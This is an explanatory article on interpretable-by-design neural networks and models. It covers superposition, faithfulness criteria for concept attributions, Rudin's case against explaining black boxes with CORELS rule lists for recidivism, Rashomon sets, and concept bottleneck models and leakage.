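# Neural networks built to be interpretable, as an alternative to explaining black boxes

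## What it means to build a network to be interpretable

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers, called weights, that are set by training rather than by a programmer. Most networks are trained only to produce accurate output, so a network can work very well even though its makers cannot say how it reaches a given answer. To address this, most researchers train the network first and then use a separate method to produce a *post-hoc explanation* of its behaviour. Others constrain the network from the start so that people can read some of its internal variables or connections. Such a model is *inherently interpretable* when the variables that serve as the explanation are part of the computation that produces the output.

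### From weights to words

Training begins with random weights. The network makes a prediction, and a formula called the *loss* measures how wrong it was. Calculus gives the direction in which to change each weight to reduce the loss. The training program shifts every weight slightly in that direction, then repeats the process with fresh examples, often hundreds of thousands of times.

For a language model, the examples are stretches of text, and the task is usually to predict the next *token*, a word or piece of a word. The loss at one position is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. With natural logarithms, a probability of one half gives a loss of 0.69, and a probability of one in a hundred gives 4.6. The average loss over text held out from training is the *validation loss*, a standard measure for comparing language models. Lower is better.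 The other measure is *training compute*, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOPs) that training takes. A common rule of thumb is six operations per weight per token of training text, so a model with 8 billion weights trained on a trillion tokens needs about 5 × 10²² FLOPs.

Nearly all large language models are transformers, which Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Speech and Language Processing*, call the standard architecture for such models. A transformer first replaces each token with a list of numbers, the *hidden state*, which a stack of layers then revises at every position. Each layer has an attention part, which brings in information from earlier positions, and a feed-forward part, which works on each position separately. Both parts add their results to the hidden state instead of overwriting it. The model Gaperon, for example, has 32 layers and a hidden state of 4,096 numbers at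 each position (*Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, 2026).

The last step turns the hidden state into a choice of word. For each token *y* in its vocabulary the model has a row of weights, W_y. It multiplies the hidden state *h* by that row, number by number, and adds up the products. The result is one score per possible next token, the *logit*:

ℓ_y = h · W_y

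A function called softmax then converts the logits into probabilities, as *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) describes. If the vocabulary held only three tokens, with logits of 3, 1 and 0, their probabilities would be about 84, 11 and 4 per cent. Since a logit is a sum, anyone who can write *h* as a sum of meaningful parts can work out how much each part added to each token's logit, but finding those parts is difficult.

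### Why the hidden states are hard to read

The 4,096 numbers would be easier to interpret if each stood for one recognisable property of the text. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) reports that this seems to be rare in large language models, where single units often respond to several unrelated things. It attributes this to *superposition*, in which a network stores more features (properties of the input) than it has dimensions by giving each feature a direction in the space of hidden states and letting the directions overlap.

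Three features in two dimensions are enough to see how this works. Take "football", "French" and "poetry", and represent them by three arrows of length 1, spaced 120 degrees apart like the corners of an equilateral triangle:

- football = (1, 0)
- French = (−0.5, 0.87)
- poetry = (−0.5, −0.87)

If a text is French and nothing else, the hidden state is (−0.5, 0.87). To read out a feature, the network multiplies each number in the hidden state by the matching number in that feature's arrow and adds the results. French scores 1, and football and poetry each score −0.5. Those two unwanted scores are called *interference*. A ReLU, which turns every negative number into zero, removes them, so the network recovers all three features perfectly from two numbers.

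It can do so only when the features do not occur together. When a text is both French and about football, each of the two scores 0.5 instead of 1. When all three features are present at full strength, the arrows cancel and the hidden state is (0, 0), the same as for a text with none of them. Superposition is therefore useful when features are sparse, meaning that each is absent most of the time, as most topics are absent from most sentences. A person also cannot interpret the two numbers separately, because a first number of −0.5 could mean either French or poetry.

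Elhage and colleagues trained small networks to do this kind of packing on synthetic data. When the network had five dimensions for 20 features that were nearly always present, it kept the five most important and dropped the rest. As the researchers made the features rarer, the network represented more of them at overlapping angles. A version without the ReLU never did this. When the features were uniform, the researchers found triangles like the one above, in which each feature has two thirds of a dimension. They write that it is "very unclear what to generalize to real networks".

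Later toy experiments in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) found that models represent more frequent features better, and that weight decay, a routine training setting that shrinks weights, changes the amount of superposition. This is mildly encouraging for anyone who hopes to design the problem away, because it means superposition depends partly on training choices. The problem persists in ordinary models. In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) regard interference as a central issue for anyone who wants to move from explaining one output to reasoning about a model more broadly.

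### Explaining afterwards and building in

Post-hoc methods try to recover the meaningful parts from a finished network. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the developer Guide Labs, identifies a gap in each of the main ones. A *probe* is a small classifier that predicts some property from the hidden state. Its success shows that the information is present, but not whether the network uses it. Gradient methods measure how the output responds to a tiny change in the input, but users usually want to know what would happen if a word were removed. Other methods replace the word with a blank that did not appear in the network's training data, so the output may reflect little more than how the network handles unfamiliar input. Sparse autoencoders, which break hidden states into a large dictionary of features, learn from a frozen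 model, and nothing in their training guarantees that the model uses those features in its computation.

Guide Labs builds a product that competes with these methods, and the paper claims that they come without a guarantee, which is a much weaker claim than that they fail. In *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models*, a survey in the proceedings of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), Gao, Meng and colleagues (2026) see real strength in post-hoc work that intervenes directly on a network's components, but they object that its findings are so fine-grained that they are hard to assemble into an account of the whole network.

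To separate the two approaches, the survey counts a design as intrinsically interpretable if its readable components lie on the critical computation path, so that changing them directly changes the output. A probe fails this test because deleting it leaves the model unchanged. Gao and colleagues also admit hybrids with a *side channel*, a path by which information reaches the output without passing through any labelled variable, and describe them as giving up some fidelity for capability. A network could therefore pass the test even if its readable part contributes very little to the output.

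The survey sorts the designs into five families:

- *Functional transparency* gives the computation a form that people can read as mathematics, such as a sum of curves with one curve per input variable.
- *Concept alignment* ties internal variables to concepts, properties that a person can recognise and name, most often through a concept bottleneck, a layer of named concepts through which the prediction must pass.
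- *Representational decomposability* splits the hidden state into separate parts that people can inspect or alter one at a time, for instance one vector for each sense of a word.
- *Explicit modularization* divides the network into many small "experts" and adds a router that picks which of them handle a given input.
- *Latent sparsity induction* keeps a more or less standard architecture but trains it so that most connections or activations are off, as in weight-sparse transformers, where most weights are exactly zero.

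The families overlap, and all of them can reduce a network's expressive power or make it harder to train. They also differ in what they leave for people to do. Concept alignment supplies labels in advance. Sparsity reduces how much there is to interpret, but somebody still has to interpret it, and Gao and colleagues point out that a sparse unit may still respond to several unrelated things. Most of these designs have so far run only at small or moderate scale.

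An explanation can also be false even when it is part of the model's computation. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish *faithfulness*, how accurately an explanation reflects what the model computes, from *plausibility*, how convincing people find it. Their example is a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, with an explanation that is convincing but wrong about the model. The judge would be better off with no explanation. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that inherent interpretability is only a claim until someone proves it, and that models said to have it should face the same tests as post-hoc methods. For example, many researchers had treated attention, which assigns numerical weights to the input words, as a built-in explanation of which words mattered, until several studies cast doubt on it.

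A typical test of faithfulness is an *intervention*, in which researchers erase the words that the explanation ranks highest and see whether the output changes. Jacovi and Goldberg also argue for asking how faithful an explanation is, and on which inputs, rather than treating the result as pass or fail, since any explanation simpler than the model will be wrong somewhere.

### Guide Labs' five conditions

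Madsen and colleagues turn these demands into a definition with numbers in it. They begin with the logit and ask for a design that splits it into named contributions:

ℓ_y = Σ φ_c(y) + ρ(y)

Here φ_c(y) is what concept *c* adds to the logit of token *y*, and ρ(y) is the residual, the part of the logit that no concept accounts for. Suppose the logit for the word "goal" is 6.0, with 4.0 from a concept labeled "football", 0.5 from other named concepts and 1.5 from the residual. This breakdown counts as an inherently interpretable account only if five conditions hold.

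*Nativeness* means that the football variable is part of the computation that yields the 6.0. If it isn't, the explanation describes a variable that the computation doesn't use, as a probe may, and there is no true contribution to report.

*Agreement* means that the explanation predicts the effect of an intervention to within a stated tolerance, ξ. If it predicts that removing the concept "football" will lower the logit by 4.0, and the logit falls by 3.9, the error is 0.1, and agreement holds if that is no more than ξ. When agreement fails, a person who turns a concept down to correct the model's behaviour gets a different change from the one they expected. In a design where the contributions add up to the logit, agreement is exact and ξ is zero.

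*Validity* requires that training has prepared the network for the kind of intervention being made. Blanking out a word is a fair test if the model saw many blanked-out words in training. An edit to a concept must stay within the range of values that the variable normally takes. If the intervention is not valid, the measured effect may simply be due to unfamiliar input.

*Interpretation* means that a variable's label is right. Madsen and colleagues imagine a variable labeled "sports" that also carries hidden information about gender. Even if the arithmetic is flawless and the first three conditions are met, the reader can get a false idea of what drove the output. This fault, in which a concept variable carries information beyond what its label describes, is called *leakage*.

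*Coverage* means that the named variables account for at least a stated fraction, ζ, of the prediction, and that the developer reports the remainder. In the example, the named variables supply 4.5 of 6.0, or three quarters. If the residual were 5.8, the sum would still be exact, but the named variables would explain almost none of the prediction.

The paper groups the first three as causal faithfulness and the last two as semantic faithfulness. The division is useful because the two kinds require different evidence. Running the model with and without an edit settles questions of causal faithfulness, and Jacovi and Goldberg insist that human opinion should play no part in this. Human readers are needed to judge whether "football" is a fair name for a variable.

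A developer who sets ξ high or ζ low can satisfy the definition with a poor explanation, so saying that a model meets it means little without those values. The definition is also deliberately narrow. Madsen and colleagues call it "a targeted guarantee for specified attribution queries" and say they do not claim that people can understand the entire model. In their language model, the concept layer sits between the transformer and the final scoring step and holds 4 per cent of the weights. A reader can learn from this layer that the concept "football" raised the score of "goal", but not why the transformer switched "football" on.

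### Several properties under one name

Such a specific definition partly answers Lipton's older complaint, in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016), that researchers called models interpretable without saying what they meant, and that the word covered several different properties. A model has *simulatability* if a person can step through the whole calculation in reasonable time, and *decomposability* if each input, weight and step has an intuitive meaning of its own. *Algorithmic transparency* is a property of the training method. Mathematicians can prove that training a linear model will reach a unique solution, but they cannot prove this for deep networks. Post-hoc explanation is a separate kind of interpretability, and Lipton notes that it is the only kind humans have.

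In practice, a model can have one of these properties without another. A rule list with thousands of rules is decomposable but too long for anyone to simulate, and Lipton argues that it could be less transparent than a compact neural network. Weights can also mislead even when they are easy to read. In a linear model of flu risk, for example, the weight on vaccination may be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age and infancy. Lipton recommended that anyone who claims interpretability first define it and then show that the model meets the definition.

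Ten years later, *Actionable Interpretability Must Be Defined in Terms of Symmetries* (Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) argues that existing definitions, including Lipton's, still provide no formal test and no rules for design. If interpretable means that a user can predict the model's output, checking this for every black-and-white image of ten by ten pixels would take 2¹⁰⁰ comparisons, about 10³⁰, which is infeasible. The paper instead proposes that the model compress its input into a few variables that carry everything relevant to the output, and that those variables mean the same to the model as to the user. This is close to a concept bottleneck without leakage. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez and colleagues, 2026) proposes judging interpretability work by whether its insights lead to concrete decisions outside interpretability research.

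Some of these senses are more useful than others for comparing models that range from a rule list of a few lines to a network with 8 billion weights. Simulatability separates the short rule lists from the other models but doesn't help compare those others, since nobody can follow billions of multiplications. Algorithmic transparency barely distinguishes one deep network from another. Three properties allow a comparison: decomposability, meaning how many parts have a role that people can name and check; faithfulness, tested by changing those parts; and coverage. The drawback to weigh against them is the performance lost or the extra compute needed because the developers wanted a model that people could read.

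## Rule lists for predicting reoffending and the argument against explaining black boxes

US courts use a commercial score called COMPAS in bail and parole decisions to estimate the chance that a person will reoffend. A list of three if-then rules turned out to be about as accurate. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, used cases like this one to make the best-known argument for readable models, which is that researchers should build interpretable models instead of explaining black boxes. The COMPAS case involves no neural network, but Gao and colleagues cite Rudin's paper in support of interpretable language models, so it matters how far her argument applies to them.

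### Rudin's argument

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, is mainly concerned with decisions that seriously affect people's lives, such as those about bail, medical treatment or credit. A black box, in Rudin's usage, is a model that is too complicated for anyone to follow, or one that its owner keeps secret. The argument has four steps and a conclusion:

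1. In a high-stakes decision, people need to know what the model actually computed.
2. A separate explanation of a black box does not reliably give them that.
3. An inherently interpretable model does, because its explanation is its computation.
4. For most such decisions, analysts can build an interpretable model that is about as accurate as the black box.

Therefore no organisation should use a black box for a high-stakes decision when an equally accurate interpretable model exists.

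Rudin objects to explanations first because, as Jacovi and Goldberg also point out, an explanation simpler than the model must be wrong somewhere. If it agrees with the model in 90 per cent of cases, a defendant cannot tell whether theirs is among the other 10 per cent. Even perfect agreement on the output would not mean that the reasons match. If a model predicts rearrest from age and criminal record alone, an explanation based on race could still reproduce its predictions quite well, because both variables correlate with race in the data Rudin has worked with. Rudin thinks the news organisation ProPublica made this mistake in 2016, when it fitted a linear model that included race to COMPAS scores and concluded that COMPAS depended on race.

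Rudin's logical argument proves less than she needs. It shows that no simple explanation can replace the model, but an explanation can be true without describing the whole model. For example, a bank can rerun its model to check that an applicant with $1,000 less debt would have qualified for the loan. Rudin's objection to this kind of explanation, known as a *counterfactual*, is mostly practical. Several different changes might reverse the decision, and the bank does not know which would be easiest for the applicant. This is a fair objection to the explanation's usefulness, but the explanation may still be true.

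Some of Rudin's other objections apply to COMPAS whether or not anyone explains it. The score doesn't account for how serious the current charge is, so judges have to consider that separately, and Rudin suspects that many of them don't know this. COMPAS also requires more than 130 pieces of information. If clerks mistype 1 per cent of them, and the errors are independent, about 73 per cent of forms will contain at least one mistake.

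Rudin calls the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability a myth, at least for *structured data*, meaning tables whose columns are meaningful quantities such as age or income. In a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, different algorithms performed within 1 per cent of each other on a fixed data set. The team improved performance much more by reading its models and correcting the faults it found in the data.

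### Three rules against COMPAS

Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data*, present CORELS (Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists), an algorithm that learns rule lists from data. Rudin is one of the authors. They trained it on records that ProPublica had published for people in Broward County, Florida, and it produced this list:

```
if age is 18–20 and sex is male             → predict rearrest
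else if age is 21–23 and priors are 2–3     → predict rearrest
else if priors are more than 3              → predict rearrest
else                                        → predict no rearrest
```

"Priors" are earlier offences, and "rearrest" means a new criminal charge within two years. Daniel, an invented example, is 22 and has two priors. He is too old for the first rule but meets both conditions of the second, so the list predicts rearrest and the remaining lines don't matter. If he were 24 with the same record, no rule would apply and the list would predict no rearrest. Anyone reading the list can also see grounds for objection, since it predicts rearrest for every 19-year-old man, even one with no record.

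To measure accuracy, Angelino and colleagues divided 6,907 records into ten parts, trained on nine and tested on the tenth, and repeated this for each part. The lists they tested differ slightly from the one above, and most have 21–22 in place of 21–23. Their mean accuracy was 66.5 per cent. COMPAS reached 66.0 per cent when a score of 5 or more out of 10 was counted as a prediction of rearrest. The results varied by almost 2 percentage points from one part to another, so the half-point difference is not meaningful. About 46 per cent of the people had a new charge within two years, so always predicting "no" would be right 54 per cent of the time, and neither result is impressive by comparison.

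COMPAS is also an odd choice of black box, because experts designed it by hand and Rudin says its documentation suggests that it would count as interpretable if its owner published it. The comparison therefore shows that a secret formula with 130 inputs was no more accurate than a public one with three, which is evidence about secrecy more than complexity. A better test of complexity is that random forests, support vector machines and several other standard algorithms did no better than CORELS on the same records, though none of them was a neural network. The choice of algorithm did matter when the task was to predict whether officers would find a weapon, using police records of street stops in New York. Logistic regression and two other methods found the most weapons but also raised the most false alarms, while CORELS found fewer weapons and raised relatively few false alarms.

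The list is no fairer than COMPAS by the measure that concerned ProPublica. Both wrongly predict rearrest more often for black defendants than for white ones. Race is not an input to the list, and when Angelino and colleagues let CORELS use race, none of the best lists included it. On average, black defendants in the data were younger than white defendants and had more recorded crimes (4.4 against 2.6), which may account for the difference. Because the list's three rules are visible, people can at least argue about whether age and past charges are acceptable grounds for keeping someone in jail.

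### How CORELS proves that no better list exists

Most algorithms for learning rules are greedy: they add the rule that helps most at each step and never reconsider. CORELS instead looks for the list with the lowest possible value of

R = (share of training records misclassified) + λ × (number of rules)

Here λ is the penalty for each rule in the list. In the rearrest experiments it was 0.005, so adding a rule was worthwhile only if it corrected the predictions for at least half a per cent of the records. The roughly 122 candidate conditions, such as "age 18–20 and male", can form 1.8 million three-rule lists and almost 25 billion five-rule lists, and longer lists are possible.

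CORELS avoids checking every list by using *branch and bound*. The first rule that fits a person determines their prediction, so later rules cannot undo an early mistake. The share of records that a list's opening rules misclassify, plus λ for each of those rules, is therefore the minimum R for every list that begins with them. Suppose the best list so far has three rules and misclassifies 33.5 per cent of the records, which gives R = 0.335 + 0.015 = 0.350. CORELS then tries a pair of opening rules that already misclassify 34.5 per cent of the records. Every list that starts with this pair has an R of at least 0.345 + 0.010 = 0.355, so CORELS can discard millions of lists without checking them.

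Other shortcuts raise the minimum further. If two people have the same age, sex and record but only one is charged again, any rule list must get one of them wrong. CORELS counts these unavoidable errors in advance. Without this step, the program used about 250 gigabytes of memory and ran for more than two hours without finishing. With it, CORELS found the best list in about a second and took about a minute to rule out all the others. The completed search proves that no other list is better, and Angelino and colleagues call this proof a certificate of optimality.

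The certificate of optimality shows that no other rule list made from the candidate conditions scores better on the training records at the chosen λ. It doesn't show that the list will be the most accurate on new people or that no other kind of model would do better. A complete search also makes a poor result easier to diagnose, because it rules out a failed search as the cause. The fault must lie with the candidate conditions, the penalty or rule lists themselves. When a greedy algorithm produces a poor list, the search could also be at fault.

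### Why an accurate simple model often exists

One success in Florida does not show that simple models will do well elsewhere. Rudin's general reason to expect it is the *Rashomon set*, the set of all models whose accuracy is close to the best. The statistician Leo Breiman took the name from Kurosawa's 1950 film, in which four characters give different accounts of the same crimes. Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, define the set as

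{ f : L(f) ≤ L(f*) + θ }

where L is the error on the training data, f* is the best model in the class and θ is the tolerance. If the best model is wrong 33.5 per cent of the time and θ is 5 percentage points, the set contains every model that is wrong up to 38.5 per cent of the time. The share of all possible models that belong to the set is the *Rashomon ratio*.

The larger the set of accurate models, the more likely it is to include a simple one. If 1 per cent of 100,000 possible models are accurate enough, and 526 simple models are scattered at random among the 100,000, the chance that at least one simple model is accurate enough is above 99 per cent. If only 0.1 per cent are accurate enough, it takes 5,156 simple models to give the same chance.

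Simple models are not a random sample, as Semenova and colleagues acknowledge. The ratios they measured are also far smaller than those in the example. They call a ratio large when it is around 10⁻³⁷ per cent, and at that level a random sample would need more than 10³⁹ models to be likely to include a good one. So the lottery argument cannot explain their results. They also prove a version without random sampling, which requires that every accurate complex model has a simple model close to it and that small changes to a model change its error only slightly. The first condition fails if the simple models are bunched together far from the accurate ones, and a large Rashomon set does not help in that case. Semenova and colleagues say that most of their conditions are hard to verify in practice.

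The evidence that simple models do well is therefore mainly empirical. Semenova and colleagues ran five algorithms, from logistic regression to boosted trees, on 38 public data sets, most with 15 to 25 columns. They estimated the Rashomon ratio by sampling decision trees up to seven levels deep. Wherever the ratio was large, all five algorithms performed within about 5 percentage points of each other, and the simpler ones continued to perform well on new data.

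*Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) turns this into a rule of thumb that if several different algorithms perform about equally well, the Rashomon set is probably large and a simple model may exist. This reverses the finding of Semenova and colleagues, who saw that large sets went with similar performance, but also found data sets where the algorithms performed similarly and the measured ratio was small. The rule is still an easy way to decide whether a search is worth trying, though it can't guarantee that the search will succeed.

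### Equally accurate models with different reasons

In *Implications of Model Indeterminacy for Explanations of Automated Decisions*, Brunet, Anderson and Zemel (2022) found that post-hoc explanations of different models that solve the same problem about equally well could be inconsistent and even contradict each other. For example, a bank could reject an applicant because of a short credit history, retrain its model, and then reject the same applicant because of high debt, with no change in overall accuracy.

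Post-hoc methods can add instability. SHAP, a popular method, divides the credit for a prediction among the input variables. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, report that its results can differ substantially between runs, even for the same person and trained model. An interpretable model avoids this added instability because its reasons are fixed once it is trained. Combining several models into an ensemble reduces the disagreement between models, according to *Consistent Explanations in the Face of Model Indeterminacy via Ensembling* (2023), but people must then read several models instead of one.

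Equally good models can disagree even when they are interpretable. Of the ten lists that CORELS learned from overlapping parts of the Florida data, about seven had the form described above, and about three had an extra rule that predicts rearrest for people aged 23 to 25 with two or three priors. If Daniel were 24 and had two priors, the first kind of list would predict no rearrest and the second would predict rearrest. Each list was provably the best for the records it was trained on, and its rules fully and faithfully explain its predictions.

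Rudin regards this freedom as an advantage, because an expert can choose whichever accurate model makes most sense. That is reasonable if the expert has grounds for choosing, but somebody's judgement, rather than the data, may then decide Daniel's case. The reason he receives correctly describes how the list reached its prediction, but it may not explain why people reoffend.

No amount of similar data will settle that question, as *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) shows with a short piece of probability. Let *o* stand for everything in the records and *z* for a hidden cause. Any account of how the two are related, q(z | o), gives a joint distribution

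p(o, z) = p(o) · q(z | o)

and adding up over all values of *z* always gives back p(o), the same records. For instance, one account might attribute every new charge in Florida to a person's tendency to offend, and another might attribute half of them to heavier policing. Both are consistent with 46 per cent of people being charged again, so accuracy on the records can't favour either.

Court records can also be incomplete. If a court detains someone before trial, nobody finds out whether that person would have turned up. *Confronting Label Indeterminacy in Automated Bail Decisions* (2026) compares ways of filling in these missing outcomes and finds that the choice of method can affect the results at least as much as the choice of model. A rule list trained on the filled-in outcomes would be easy to read, but its rules would not show the guesses behind them.

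### Existence is not discovery

Even when an accurate simple model exists, it "may be hard to find", as Rudin concedes, and computer scientists have proved that finding the best one is hard in the worst case. The CORELS timings illustrate how quickly the difficulty grows. On the New York street stops, with 46 candidate conditions, the search took 0.6 seconds when λ was 0.04 and the best list had two rules. With λ at 0.01 and three rules, it took 70 seconds. With λ at 0.0025, which allowed best lists of six to ten rules, it took almost half an hour. Angelino and colleagues say the method is for problems that are "large (not massive)".

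Rudin replies that in a high-stakes decision, the time of analysts and computers costs less than a flawed model. This is persuasive for a court system that will use one model on thousands of people, but less so for a small hospital, and Rudin admits that many organisations have nobody trained to do the work. Rudin also reports never having found a high-stakes problem that needed a black box, and *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) expresses doubt that one is ever necessary. Rudin's long experience makes this testimony useful, but Rudin also co-wrote the CORELS and Rashomon papers, so much of the evidence comes from one circle of researchers.

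Rudin's main policy proposal is to ban black boxes from certain high-stakes decisions whenever an equally accurate interpretable model exists. But such a model can exist before anyone has found it, so a company could try in good faith to comply and still break the rule because it missed a model that a rival might later find. Rudin's weaker proposal avoids this problem by requiring anyone who introduces a black box to report how accurate interpretable methods were on the same task. The company would have to try those methods, and the public could judge whether the extra accuracy was worth the loss of transparency.

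### From tables to pictures and text

Like a rule list, a *scoring system* is a readable model for data in tables. It gives points for a few facts and adds them up. Rudin gives an example that predicts arrest within three years of release from prison. It adds one point for two or more prior arrests, one for an age of 18 to 24, and one for each of two other items about past arrests. It subtracts one for an age of 40 or over. A 20-year-old with two prior arrests and no points from the other two items has a score of 2, which corresponds to a risk of 73.1 per cent. A score of 1 corresponds to a risk of 50 per cent.

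A *generalised additive model* replaces the points with curves:

F(x) = f₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + …

Each curve shows how much one variable, such as age, adds to the total at each of its values. People can plot and read the curves one at a time, but age then has the same effect whatever the person's record. Gao and colleagues describe extensions that add terms for pairs of variables, and others that use a small neural network to learn each curve. Explainable boosting machines use boosting to learn both the curves and the pair terms, with each new small decision tree correcting the errors of the earlier ones.

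In 2018 the credit-scoring company FICO held a contest that asked entrants to build a black box that predicted loan defaults and then explain it. A team that included Rudin entered an additive model instead and won a prize. According to Rudin, interpretable models and black boxes performed equally well on the FICO data. Rudin also cites a study of medical records in which logistic regression, an even simpler additive model, matched deep neural networks. These results support the claim that interpretable models can match black boxes on tables with good columns, but they are from 2018 or earlier, so they don't show how additive models compare with the boosted trees and neural networks that people train on tables today.

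A single pixel means nothing on its own, so for images Rudin points to networks that classify a bird by comparing parts of the photograph with typical parts from training images. She says they are roughly as accurate as the ordinary networks they are based on. The comparison takes place in a layer at the end of a deep network, so people can see which parts matched but not how the earlier layers computed the match.

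Text is even harder for additive models, because a model that adds up a weight for each word would give "good" the same weight in "good" and "not good". Pair terms could fix that example, but a vocabulary of 50,000 words has 1.25 billion pairs, and many sentences depend on more than two words at once. Gao and colleagues conclude that additive models were not expressive enough for complex language tasks. They also report that Kolmogorov–Arnold networks, which put a readable curve on every connection, are often slow and unstable to train and perform worse than ordinary networks as they grow.

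Rudin's strongest evidence therefore comes from tasks that people had already made much easier by choosing columns such as "age" and "number of priors". A network that starts from pixels or words has to compute such features itself, which may make it less capable. A concept bottleneck is meant to keep the advantage of a table by having the network fill in the named columns.

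## Concept bottleneck models for birds and knee X-rays

A concept bottleneck model is a network in two parts. The first part takes raw input, such as a photograph, and predicts values for named concepts like "black wings" or "bone spurs". The second part predicts the answer from those values alone. Earlier researchers had tried the idea, but Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, gave it the form that most later work uses. Their networks had accuracy close to that of ordinary networks, and a person could correct a concept's value and get a new prediction. Other researchers then found that the values often carry information that the concepts' names don't describe.

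### Two functions and two losses

The first function, g, maps an input x to k numbers, one per concept. The second, f, maps those numbers to the label:

ŷ = f(g(x))

Training requires examples that people have annotated with both the label y and the true concepts c, but at test time the model needs only x. To convert an ordinary network, Koh and colleagues resize one of its layers to k units and add a loss that pulls each unit towards its concept. There are then two losses: L_C measures the error in the concepts and L_Y the error in the label. They tried three ways of training:

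- *Independent* training fits g to the true concepts, and separately fits f to predict the label from the true concepts. At test time f receives g's imperfect predictions for the first time.
- *Sequential* training fits g first and then trains f on g's predictions, so f can adapt to g's usual mistakes.
- *Joint* training fits both at once by minimising L_Y + λL_C.

A very large λ makes joint training behave like sequential training, and a λ near zero gives an ordinary network. Joint training is the only one of the three methods in which the label loss also changes g. This helps accuracy, but it can also push g's concept values away from the truth if that helps f predict the label.

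### Accuracy on the two tasks

The bird task uses CUB, a set of 11,788 photographs of 200 species. Crowdworkers had marked the attributes of each bird, and their answers were noisy, so Koh and colleagues took a majority vote within each species. If crowdworkers had marked more than half of the crows as having black wings, every crow got that label. This left 112 yes-or-no concepts.

For the knee task, the network grades the severity of osteoarthritis from 0 to 3. The dataset contains 36,369 X-rays from 4,172 patients. Radiologists had assessed 10 concepts, such as bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space.

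| Model | Knee grade (root mean square error) | Bird species (share wrong) |
|---|---|---|
| Independent bottleneck | 0.435 | 24.0% |
| Sequential bottleneck | 0.418 | 24.3% |
| Joint bottleneck | 0.418 | 19.9% |
| Ordinary network | 0.441 | 17.5% |

On knee X-rays, the bottleneck did not make predictions worse, and the sequential model matched the ordinary network with about a quarter of the training data. On birds, the bottleneck lowered accuracy by 2.4 to 6.8 percentage points. The likely reason is that radiologists use these same knee features to assign the grade, so the concepts contain most of what defines the label, whereas the 112 bird attributes were never meant to define a species.

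Koh and colleagues also used linear probes to read the same concepts from the ordinary network after it had been trained. The probes got 9.3 per cent of the bird concepts wrong, against 3.4 per cent for the independent and sequential bottlenecks. This is a good argument for building concepts in when the developer knows beforehand which ones people will want, though a more flexible probe might have read the concepts more accurately.

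In another test, they pasted each species onto its own kind of scenery for training and shuffled the scenery for testing. A robin always shown against the sky in training might appear on a grassy plain in the test. The ordinary network misclassified 62.7 per cent of these birds and the joint bottleneck 48.2 per cent. Several species share a concept such as black wings, so the scenery predicts the concept less reliably than it predicts the species. Koh and colleagues don't expect an arbitrary set of concepts to protect as well against changes in scenery.

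### Correcting a concept at test time

If a radiologist notices that the model has marked a flaw in the image as a bone spur, the radiologist can change that value, and f will recompute the grade. Koh and colleagues simulated this by replacing predicted concepts with the recorded ones. Correcting two of the ten knee concepts reduced the error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. No radiologist took part, and the researchers say it would take careful human studies to show that a radiologist working with the model does better than either alone.

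The bird model needed several corrections before it improved much, partly because the simulation chose at random which attributes to correct. Koh and colleagues call these results optimistic because the simulated expert never makes mistakes. The corrections also copied the majority-vote labels, so each one gave the network information about the species as a whole, not only about the bird in the photograph.

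The training method made a large difference to how much corrections helped. With all ten knee concepts corrected, the independent model was the most accurate, as expected, because its f had learned from true concept values. A joint knee model with λ at 0.01 became slightly less accurate when the simulation supplied the true concepts. On birds, corrections did not help the joint model, which was the most accurate bottleneck model without them. Koh and colleagues attribute this partly to the crude way they had to set its concept values, which were logits rather than probabilities. A variant that used probabilities responded better to corrections but got 22.4 per cent of species wrong instead of 19.9. Leakage is a more general explanation.

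### How a concept can carry the answer

Take a network that must tell cats from dogs using only the concepts "fur" and "tail", an example from Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez (2022), in *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models*. Suppose that every animal in the data has both. The true concepts are then identical for cats and dogs, and nobody could use them to do better than a coin toss. But joint training could arrive at these values (the numbers are invented):

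| Photograph | Fur | Tail | Score for "cat": 200 × (fur − tail) | Probability of "cat" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 0.97 | 0.95 | 4 | 98% |
| Dog | 0.95 | 0.97 | −4 | 2% |

All four concept predictions are right, and the classes are almost perfectly separated. Compared with predicting 0.96 for everything, these values raise the concept loss by about 0.0001 and lower the label loss from 0.69 to 0.02. The change reduces the total loss for any λ up to 6,000. Koh and colleagues used a λ of 1 for knees and 0.01 for birds.

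The explanation still describes the arithmetic exactly. In the cat photograph, fur adds 194 to the score and tail subtracts 190, which leaves 4. Both variables are part of the computation, and anyone can predict exactly how changing either one will affect the score. In Madsen and colleagues' terms, nativeness and agreement hold but *interpretation* fails, because the variable labelled "fur" also encodes which animal is in the photograph. It is false to say that the network chose "cat" because of the fur, since the dog has fur too.

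Correcting a concept can then make the prediction worse. If a user sees that the dog has fur and sets that concept to 1, the score becomes 200 × (1 − 0.97) = 6, and the network gives a 99.8 per cent probability that the dog is a cat. If the user sets both concepts to 1, the score is zero and the network again gives cat and dog equal probability.

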